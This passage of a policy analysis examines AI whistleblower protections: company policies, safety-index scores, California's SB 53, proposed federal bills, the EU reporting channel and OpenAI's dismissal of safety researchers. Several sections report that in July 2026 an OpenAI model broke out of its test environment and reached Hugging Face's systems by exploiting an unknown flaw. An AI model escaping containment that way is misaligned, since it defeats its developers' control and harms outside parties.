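- **What counts as a concern.** OpenAI now treats AI safety concerns as a category of their own, with examples such as gaps in testing or a breach of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. AIWI counts this as a partial improvement too.
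- **When reporters hear back.** OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

The deadlines are less useful than they seem to an employee worried about AI safety, because they are part of OpenAI's procedure for misconduct. In its separate procedure for AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell someone who reports anonymously when the review is over, but gives no date. It also states that this review is not a formal investigation and is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The misconduct procedure covers reports of a deliberate breach of a safety policy, but an employee who thinks that colleagues have honestly underestimated a danger gets the looser one. AIWI praises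 the deadlines in its preliminary review without drawing this distinction.

AIWI lists five areas in which its criticisms remain unanswered or the position is unclear:

- Employees still can't tell whether they could enforce the ban on retaliation beyond what the law already provides.
- OpenAI gives too little detail to show that the people handling reports are independent of its lawyers and executives.
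- It offers no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the result.
- It promises to seek consent before revealing a reporter's identity only in the appendix for the EU.
- It says nothing about measuring how well the system works or reporting on it to the board, staff or public.

AIWI also found no commitment to several practices that California's SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the reporter. OpenAI may follow these practices without mentioning them in the policy.

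AIWI's preliminary review does not discuss OpenAI's definition of retaliation, which includes subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". One insider who answered AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. A poor performance review would be one such consequence, and the employee would have to show that it was not honest.

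AIWI promised fuller evaluations of both companies' policies, but none appears among the five newest items on its publications list, which runs to July 2026.

### Where the companies stand

The latest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July using evidence up to 3 June. The institute scores each whistleblowing system from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as anonymous reporting and the right to appeal, and averages the results.

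| Company | What outsiders can read | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling rules; the broader policy is internal | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy; the whistleblowing policy is internal | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats | 1.0 |
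| Mistral | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | 0.5 |

The institute gives credit for answers to its questionnaire, so Google scores slightly higher than OpenAI even though nobody outside Google can read its full policy. A company that answers well therefore loses little by staying at Level 0. This gives companies less reason to publish their policies, which the institute itself calls on them to do.

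Small differences in the scores mean little. The institute gives OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it and AIWI had listed it as a strength of the policy's 2024 version. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average by a quarter of a point, bringing it almost level with Anthropic's.

All six companies, and the three Chinese ones in the Index, score zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. This gap matters because a company's conduct can undermine reasonable policy scores, as the institute says Meta's does. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

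AIWI's ratings are out of date. A copy of its table saved in June 2026 still marked Anthropic's policy as unpublished, although in December 2025 AIWI had counted Anthropic among the companies that publish. AIWI probably hadn't updated the page, which also still called OpenAI the only company to have published its policy. The rating is less likely to reflect the fact that Anthropic's published policy is only partial. The campaign relies on public comparison, so companies have less incentive to publish if they get no visible credit six months later.

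### How much of the change is AIWI's doing?

AIWI described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. No law forced Anthropic to publish, but it already had reason to work on its procedures. SB 53, which Anthropic had publicly endorsed, took effect about two weeks after AIWI reported the publication and requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists publishing a whistleblowing policy on the company's website as one way to make it available to workers.

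AIWI reports that OpenAI said it was already revising its policy when the recommendations arrived. The new text refers to SB 53 and links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page. Several recommendations also match established standards, including an EU directive that already applied to OpenAI, so some overlap was likely even without AIWI's involvement. Comparing OpenAI's drafts from before and after the discussions could show how much AIWI contributed, but neither side has published such a comparison.

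The Index also has ties to the campaign. AIWI helped with its research, and the Future of Life Institute, which supports the campaign, publishes it. Two members of the Index's 2026 review panel are connected to the coalition as well: Russell signed the call, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, one of the organisations behind it. AIWI can therefore claim some credit for whatever the Index achieved on whistleblowing, but the Index's support for publication is not an independent endorsement of the campaign.

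Google, Meta and xAI, which kept their whistleblowing policies private, offer the best test of the campaign's effect. They faced the same campaign, the same Index and the same Californian law, SB 53, as the companies that published. The law required them to provide a reporting channel but not to publish their policies. Meta is now developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. The quoted phrase comes from SB 53, and Meta has not said that it will publish the procedure.

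AIWI may well have influenced the timing and content of what Anthropic and OpenAI released, since it was in contact with OpenAI and lobbied companies both privately and publicly. But both companies had other reasons to act, and there is no sign yet that the campaign can persuade a company that has none.

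## What legal protections does it want, and how far has the law come?

AIWI wants American law to protect insiders who warn of a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. California adopted a narrow version of this protection in 2025. In Congress, the bill AIWI prefers has been in committee since May 2025, and its supporters were still campaigning for it in October 2026.

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who blow the whistle. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank. Staff of listed companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only for reports about fraud against investors or breaches of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI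 Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

Most people who build frontier AI models work in California, so its Labor Code matters most to them. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a suspected breach of any local, state or federal law, either to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It does not protect employees who warn about something dangerous but legal, and many of the feared risks from AI involve no breach of the law. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter criticized this gap in 2024.

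Federal employees already have the wider protection that AIWI wants. For decades, the Whistleblower Protection Act has covered their reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Some states have a similar rule for employees of private companies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) name New York as the only state whose protections extend beyond reports of lawbreaking, but LawAI's guide describes an Illinois statute that also covers dangers. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

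### One warning under three laws

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills. It exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and her co-authors ask what would have happened to an employee who had seen the danger coming and told the government, and the answer depends on the law.

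| Law | Whom it protects | What the employee must reasonably believe | Would it cover the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code | Employees | The company is breaking a law | Only if weak containment breaks a law |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Employees who handle serious safety risks | The model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Only if the feared harm is that large |
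| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | The company has not responded properly to a substantial and specific danger | Probably, though the company could dispute it |

SB 53 makes the older Californian law more useful. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and any employee can report the violation. If OpenAI's framework had promised secure test environments and the employee had good reason to think the company was not providing them, the report would have been protected. But if a company followed a weak framework, its employees would have no such violation to report.

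SB 53's separate rule on dangers covers the right kind of event, since its list of catastrophic risks includes a model escaping its developer's control. But the rule also depends on the size of the harm, and an employee who notices a hole in a test environment can't calculate whether the damage would reach a billion dollars. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis that Koch co-wrote, predicts that this uncertainty will deter people. It also finds the law unclear about whether everyone who works on information security qualifies, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks.

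SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. An earlier draft covered them, but its threshold for harm was 100 deaths or injuries. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes the narrower protections to bargaining with industry in the last weeks before the vote. A panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

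The proposed federal Act sets no minimum number of deaths and covers contractors, so it would help many more people. But the danger must threaten public safety, public health or national security, and a break-in at one company might not qualify. The bill also protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but that failure is harder to show than the danger itself, since OpenAI, for example, could have argued that the test environment was its response.

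None of these laws guarantees that anyone will act on a warning. According to the LawAI analysis, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and the state's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change what they are doing. Even a fully protected insider could be ignored, which is what respondents to AIWI's survey feared.

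### What AIWI would change in the federal bills

In their August 2026 article, Koch and his co-authors call the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal so far and ask Congress to fix three weaknesses in the current bills.

The bills would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who has already reported a danger, but would still let it ask staff to sign one. Many people stay silent because they don't know that such an agreement is unenforceable, or can't afford to find out in court. The article recommends copying an SEC rule that makes it an offence to impose a silencing agreement, even if nobody obeys it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

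The second fix would protect outside testers, such as academics and independent red-teamers, whose access a company can cut off if they find something inconvenient. The third would state that taking away an employee's equity counts as retaliation. The existing wording might already cover this, but an insider would have to risk their savings to find out.

The August article describes these changes as modest and well tested. A month earlier, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposed a much longer list of twelve amendments. One would delete the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, because it makes the whistleblower prove both the danger and that the company responded inadequately. The August article doesn't mention this problem, although all three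 of its authors also worked on the July paper. The omission is strange because the wording could defeat the warning the article uses as its example.

Other amendments in the July paper would:

- presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless it can show otherwise;
- let foreign staff stay and work in the country for up to two years, renewable while their case continues, if retaliation threatens their visa;
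- fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation;
- imprison managers who knowingly retaliate, for up to five years in the worst cases.

A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million. California's maximum for retaliation against a whistleblower is $10,000. The case for a larger penalty is strong, but neither a $50 million fine nor the prison terms are modest.

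The 90-day presumption would matter in cases like one the August article describes. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under AIWI's proposal, OpenAI would have to prove its account if the Act protects objections like hers.

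### Trade secrets and vague standards

A whistleblower law that protected every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. LawAI's guide adds that public warnings about a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign states reproduce it. Existing law deals with the first problem by giving people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

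The federal Act handles this objection fairly well. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the Act protects reports about dangers only if they go to the appropriate officials or to people inside the company. Reports to journalists and watchdog groups are not covered. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also concludes that the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests.

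AIWI's own proposal is more vulnerable to criticism. The July paper proposes protecting people who go public after other channels have failed, when a serious danger is imminent, or when they reasonably believe that an official report would be futile. It excludes classified information but makes no similar exception for trade secrets or for technical details that an attacker could use. The futility condition could also be very broad, because insiders who distrust the government as much as AIWI's survey respondents did could argue that reporting was pointless. The paper acknowledges that protection for going straight to the public in these cases would be new in the United States.

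Critics could also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for companies to follow. Three decades of court decisions help define the phrase, whereas nobody knows what an "appropriate" response to a danger would be. But those decisions concern government employees, and courts would still have to decide how specific a warning about an untested model can be. Bullock and Arnold expect that highly speculative fears would probably not qualify. That limit would protect companies from frivolous claims, but it might exclude some of the risks that most worry AI safety researchers.

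### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions the same day, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no further action. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the bill in mid-October 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

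In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so Sayidali and her co-authors saw the amendment as the best chance of a vote. It is unclear whether the amendment became part of the bill.

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026, is only a discussion draft. Its whistleblower section would protect reports of violations of federal law but not warnings about dangers that break no law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a serious defect and says the section would add little for Californian employees, whose state already protects reports of violations. Trahan's office has signalled that it might fix the problem.

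On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill developed from the same framework (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records nothing since. After the Hugging Face incident, one of its co-sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A binding containment rule would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who saw weak containment could then report a breach of the law and rely on California's ordinary protection.

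AIWI has analysed the laws and proposed improvements, including in a general guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), but it did not start any of this legislation. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Koch's analyses of it appeared after it became law. In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to the Senate in support of Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, and the list his office published did not include AIWI.

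### One federal rule or many state laws?

There is a good case for federal protection, because an insider's rights shouldn't depend on which state they work in. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which Obernolte and Trahan argue more broadly for national rules because AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Bullock adds that federal agencies have far more expertise and money than any state.

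The dispute is over whether federal law should also override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois most. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks preemption this broad would make it do more harm than good.

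Whistleblowers have particular reason to worry about preemption because most of their rights depend on someone having broken a law. Repealing an AI law therefore also removes the right to report breaches of it. The National Whistleblower Center and nine other organisations made this argument to congressional leaders in December 2025, in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption, since protections for reporting violations are much less useful if there are few AI laws to violate.

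Neither AIWI nor Koch signed that letter, but several people close to AIWI did, including Labenz, a donor and volunteer, and Russell and Lessig, who support its campaign on company policies. AIWI's July paper lists the letter as further reading. AIWI appears to sympathise with the coalition, but there is no sign that it helped organise it.

### The European channel

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened a reporting tool for insiders. According to Koch's biography in the July paper, he advised the office while it drafted the policy and planned how to communicate it. The biography calls the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

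The office's reporting channel opened about eight months before the EU's Whistleblowing Directive was due to cover the AI Act, on 2 August 2026. The directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws, but people who reported breaches of the AI Act to the office before that date could not count on this protection. It is unclear whether the coverage began on schedule.

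European law also focuses on breaches, but this matters less because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who warned that a model might escape could present the problem as a breach of that duty. The Directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which SB 53 does not. Koch points out in an analysis of SB 53 that this could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An employee there could send a report to Brussels, but probably couldn't rely on the Directive if an American employer dismissed them.

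### The dismissals at OpenAI

The alternative to stronger laws is trusting companies to supervise themselves. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". One was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

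OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they believe all their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs. Korbak had dealt on OpenAI's behalf with an outside evaluator examining the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

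Koch used the case to argue against self-regulation in a Fortune article with Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Amber Scorah, a co-founder of Psst. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. They add that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

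The record of late disclosure is the stronger part of their argument. The dismissals are harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whose account is right, and Wang's explanation concerns an email rather than contact with evaluators. But if a voluntary system lets a company decide which conversations with its evaluators are legitimate, employees take a risk whenever they help those evaluators more than their managers want.

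The laws that AIWI supports would not clearly have protected the three researchers either. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but a private evaluator is neither. AIWI's July amendments would protect evaluators, but an employee who spoke to one would still have to rely on the proposed exception for public disclosure, which might not apply to a private conversation.
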